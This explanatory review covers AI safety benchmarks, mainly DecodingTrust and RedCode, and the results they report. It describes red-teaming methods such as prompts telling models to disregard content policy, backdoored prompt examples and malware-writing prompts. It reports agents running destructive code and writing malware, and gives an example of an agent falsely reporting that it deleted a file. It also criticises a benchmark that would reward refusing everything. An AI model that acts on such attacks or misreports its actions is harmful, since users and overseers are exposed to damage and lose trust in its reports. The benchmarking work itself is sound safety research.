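*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in eight areas. Five are privacy, toxic language, stereotypes, fairness and moral judgment. The other three are robustness to text altered to fool the model, to unfamiliar styles or topics, and to misleading examples in the prompt. The paper marks its first six authors, including Xie, and Bo Li as lead authors. Its NeurIPS award was for datasets and benchmarks, according to AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024). A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with rules for scoring them. The team tested the March 2023 versions of both models, so the scores are now of historical interest.

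### From prompt to toxicity score

For the toxicity test, the models had to continue unfinished pieces of text from a public collection of about 100,000. The team chose 1,200 that tend to provoke toxic continuations and 1,200 harmless ones. Each model continued each text 25 times, and Perspective API, an automated online classifier, gave every continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of text $i$, and there are $N$ texts, then

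$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le 25} s_{ij}$$

This is the average score of each text's worst continuation. The team also reported the toxicity probability, the share of texts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

They ran the test with ordinary instructions and with hostile ones, which told the model to disregard OpenAI's content policy and encouraged it to be rude. They used GPT-3 as a baseline, an older model without the later training to follow instructions and avoid offensive output.

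| Model and instructions | Worst score, harmless texts | Toxicity probability, harmless texts | Worst score, provocative texts | Toxicity probability, provocative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version) | 0.43 | 31% | 0.84 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 0.13 | 1.2% | 0.37 | 32% |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.38 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, hostile | 0.76 | 99% | 0.86 | 98% |
| GPT-4, hostile | 0.91 | 100% | 0.94 | 100% |

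A toxicity probability of 100% means that every text got at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not that every continuation was toxic. If each continuation had a 10% chance of being toxic, 93% of texts would still get at least one. The worst scores are therefore more useful for comparing the two models under hostile instructions, and GPT-4's were higher. The hostile instructions appeared both in the system prompt, which a developer normally writes, and in the user's message, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary user could achieve alone.

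GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard tests of altered text, and it more often responded that it lacked information about recent events. But misleading instructions more easily got it to agree with stereotypes or approve of immoral acts, and it was more vulnerable to backdoors planted in its prompt examples. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. However, GPT-3.5 was easier to mislead when the examples contained a coincidental pattern that pointed to wrong answers.

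### Images and compressed models

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that produce images from text or answer questions about images. It covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, and robustness to hostile and unfamiliar inputs. Xie is again among the lead authors, and had earlier worked on image generators in *Ring-A-Bell* (2024).

Its safety test counts how many harmful requests a model fails to refuse and how many lead to harmful output. Among the models that answer questions about images, Gemini Pro 1.5 and GPT-4o failed to refuse almost the same share of requests, 23% and 22%, but Gemini gave harmful answers to 21% of all requests and GPT-4o to 9%.

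In the privacy tests, GPT-4o refused to guess personal traits from selfies and identity photos, but it named the right country for 98% of 1,816 street views and the right city for 60%. Every model averaged below 50% accuracy on the test for invented details, but the team had picked the questions that were hardest for three other models.

Xie also contributed to *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a study of models compressed to run more efficiently. The study tested three models and five compression methods in eight areas, and found that storing the parameters less precisely preserved trustworthiness better than deleting some of them.

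### How RedCode tests an agent

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures how often code agents act on harmful requests. Xie shares first authorship with Chengquan Guo and Xun Liu. One part of the benchmark tests whether agents will run risky code, and a smaller part tests whether they will write malware.

The team started with 25 risk scenarios. Twelve, such as deleting important files or installing software from an untrusted source, came from earlier tests of agents. They derived the other 13 from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software flaws. They wrote a short Python program for each scenario and had GPT-4 and Mistral-Large, another language model, produce variations. After discarding harmless and overlong programs, they adapted the rest to use files, websites and processes prepared for the test. They ran every program without an agent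 to confirm that it had the intended effect, and kept 30 per scenario, or 750 in all.

GPT-4 then translated these into Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system. Five scenarios didn't transfer, for reasons such as missing software libraries, which left 20 scenarios and 600 programs. GPT-4 also wrote two plain-language versions of every program: a brief summary, like a request from someone who can't program, and a detailed step-by-step description. With the code itself, that makes three forms:

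$$3 \times (25 \times 30 + 20 \times 30) = 3 \times (750 + 600) = 4{,}050$$

The agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no real damage. Earlier benchmarks had a language model read a record of an agent's behavior and judge whether it was safe. Guo and colleagues object that such judges make mistakes and that the record may lack the evidence needed to judge correctly. For example, an agent might report that it had deleted a file when the file was still there.

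They therefore wrote a checking script for each scenario. If the task was to delete a file, the script looks for the file afterwards. If it was to stop a process, the script checks whether the process is still running. For some tasks, such as reading a protected file, the script searches the agent's output for text that the file is known to contain. Each case has one of three outcomes:

- **Rejection:** the agent refuses the request.
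- **Attack success:** the agent carries out the request and the risky effect occurs.
- **Execution failure:** the agent doesn't refuse, but the effect doesn't occur.

The rejection rate and attack success rate are the shares of cases with the first two outcomes.

The scripts are better at detecting damage than refusals. They identify refusals by set phrases, such as apologies, and look for these before checking for the risky effect. A script would therefore record a rejection if an agent deleted a file and then apologized for an unrelated error, and an execution failure if the agent refused in unusual words. Commands that the agent's software blocks can also count as rejections, so the rejection rate doesn't measure only the model's judgment.

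### Results for 19 agents

Each of the 19 agents combined a language model with one of three frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents refused most often when a request threatened the operating system or its files. Of the individual scenarios, they most often refused to make an everyday command trigger a destructive one. They rarely refused to run code with technical flaws, such as predictable encryption keys.

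Some of the agents' caution depended on obvious warning words. In one scenario, agents had to retrieve a page whose web address contained a word such as "dangerous". One agent refused 23% of these requests, but only 0.8% when the team replaced the words with random characters and left the pages unchanged.

Agents also refused requests in plain language less often than requests written as code. GPT-3.5's results on the Python cases are typical in this respect. They include an extra version of the code prompts in which the user urges the agent to run the program.

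| Form of the request | Rejection | Attack success | Execution failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 79.3% | 1.6% |
| Code, with urging | 33.6% | 64.5% | 1.9% |
| Brief summary | 10.0% | 69.1% | 20.9% |
| Step-by-step description | 5.3% | 88.4% | 6.3% |

The agent refused the brief summaries less often than code, but fewer of the attacks succeeded because it had to write the program itself and often got it wrong. Agents that become better programmers without becoming more cautious should therefore do more damage in these cases. Urging GPT-3.5 to run the code backfired, perhaps because it made the request look suspicious.

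Safety reminders helped only a little. The most effective one lowered attack success from 79.3% to 62.1% for code and from 88.4% to 83.2% for step-by-step descriptions.

Comparisons between frameworks are less reliable. OpenCodeInterpreter was the safest overall, which the team attributes to restrictions built into its software. ReAct generally refused more than CodeAct, and the team suggests that reasoning before each action helps. But the instructions alone could explain this difference, because the team listed rejection as one of ReAct's four possible actions and encouraged CodeAct to execute code whenever possible.

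### Requests for malware

For the malware test, the team wrote 160 prompts, 20 in each of eight categories such as ransomware and spyware. Each prompt gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the agent has to write the rest. This format resembles an ordinary programming exercise, and models that refuse a plain request for malware often accept one in this form.

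The agent built on GPT-4 refused 11.3% of the prompts, and the one built on Claude Opus refused 96.9%. Giving a model tools often made it more compliant. GPT-3.5, for example, refused 87.5% of the prompts on its own and 30.6% as an agent that could test its code and revise it up to five times. But little of the resulting code resembled known malware. VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, flagged 5.6% of the GPT-4 agent's answers, the highest share for any agent.

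Guo and colleagues also compared the models' success at writing malware with their scores on HumanEval, a standard programming test. The correlation was 0.448, which they describe as moderate to almost strong. But it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (0.448² ≈ 0.20), and with nine models it could easily arise by chance. The malware scores also reflect willingness as well as skill, since Claude Opus programs well but scored close to zero on malware because it refused.

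The team used GPT-4 to score the malware, although they had objected to such judges in the other part of the benchmark. Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of malicious-code prompts, including RedCode, in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. None of the original papers reported how well human raters agreed on what counts as a refusal, so there was no human baseline for checking automated judges. This matters less for the risky-code cases, where scripts can check the sandbox directly.

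### Is running flawed code unsafe?

RedCode treats running flawed code as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. One scenario involves a program that doesn't handle unexpected input, and another involves a list that contains the same key twice. Running either in a sandbox harms nobody. A student might want to see what goes wrong, and a programmer often has to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

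Guo and colleagues reply that such code becomes dangerous when someone puts it into a real system. If a program encrypts passwords badly, for example, attackers can recover them. This gives an agent good reason to warn the user, but only weak reason to refuse to run the program. The scoring ignores warnings, so running the code counts as a successful attack even if the agent first points out the flaw. The low refusal rates for flawed code are therefore much weaker evidence of danger than the results for deleting files or leaking passwords.

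The benchmark also contains no harmless requests, so an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that Meta released the same year, measured unnecessary refusals using harmless requests that resemble malicious ones.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) partly filled the gap in *SkillShield* when they used RedCode to test safety instructions for agents. They also gave the agents 731 ordinary software tasks, and the instructions led to safety refusals in only 0.14% of cases on average. But most ordinary tasks don't resemble attacks. A harder test would pair each risky request with a similar-looking legitimate one, such as deleting a temporary file instead of a system file.

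### Newer agents and newer tests

The 2024 scores are a poor guide to current agents, but Wu and colleagues have since tested six newer models on RedCode, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B. Without added protection, the models refused an average of 11.5% of the requests to run risky code and carried out 67.4%. Refusal rates for the malware prompts ranged from zero for Nemotron-Nano-9B to 78.8% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The six did not include Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's flagship models, which may behave quite differently.

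The framework strongly affected how often models refused. Seed 1.6 Flash refused 36.2% of the malware prompts in one framework and 3.8% in another, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused 13.8% in the first and 37.5% in the second. A refusal rate measured in only one framework can therefore be misleading.

The same experiments show that a developer who prepares an agent for RedCode's published scenarios could get an excellent score without making the agent nearly as safe elsewhere. Wu and colleagues wrote safety instructions based on half of RedCode's cases and tested them on the other half. When the instructions dealt with a single scenario, DeepSeek's attack success rate in that scenario fell from 79.0% to as little as 3.8%. With broader instructions that left out the scenario being tested, it fell only to 43.9%.

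Broad evaluations like DecodingTrust also age. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on a workshop series about trustworthy language technology, counts DecodingTrust among the first such frameworks but describes them as snapshots in time.

Later benchmarks support some of RedCode's findings. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) tested six models by actively trying to manipulate the agents. Attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time when the request described the code in words, 55.6% when it was a plain instruction and 48.4% when it contained the code itself. The agents resisted obvious threats much better than hidden ones. The study isn't wholly independent of Xie's collaborators, since Qinbin Li had worked with her on LLM-PBE.

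Young and Moody describe two more tests from 2025. In CIRCLE, which asks models to run programs that use up a computer's memory, processing power or disk space, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of risky requests and GPT-4.1 only 0.5%. In JAWS-Bench, agents accepted 61% of malicious requests when they started with an empty folder. When it held a partly written malicious program, about 71% of attacks succeeded. Young and Moody warn against comparing refusal rates across benchmarks because the requests and scoring rules differ too much. Still, the results show that low refusal rates were not unique to RedCode.

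*ORBIT* (2026) adapts all 160 of RedCode's malware prompts for teams of agents in which separate members design, write, review and test the code. Xie also co-wrote *RedCodeAgent* (2025), on automatically finding weaknesses in code agents that a fixed set of cases would miss, and *GuardAgent* (2025), on protecting agents while they work.
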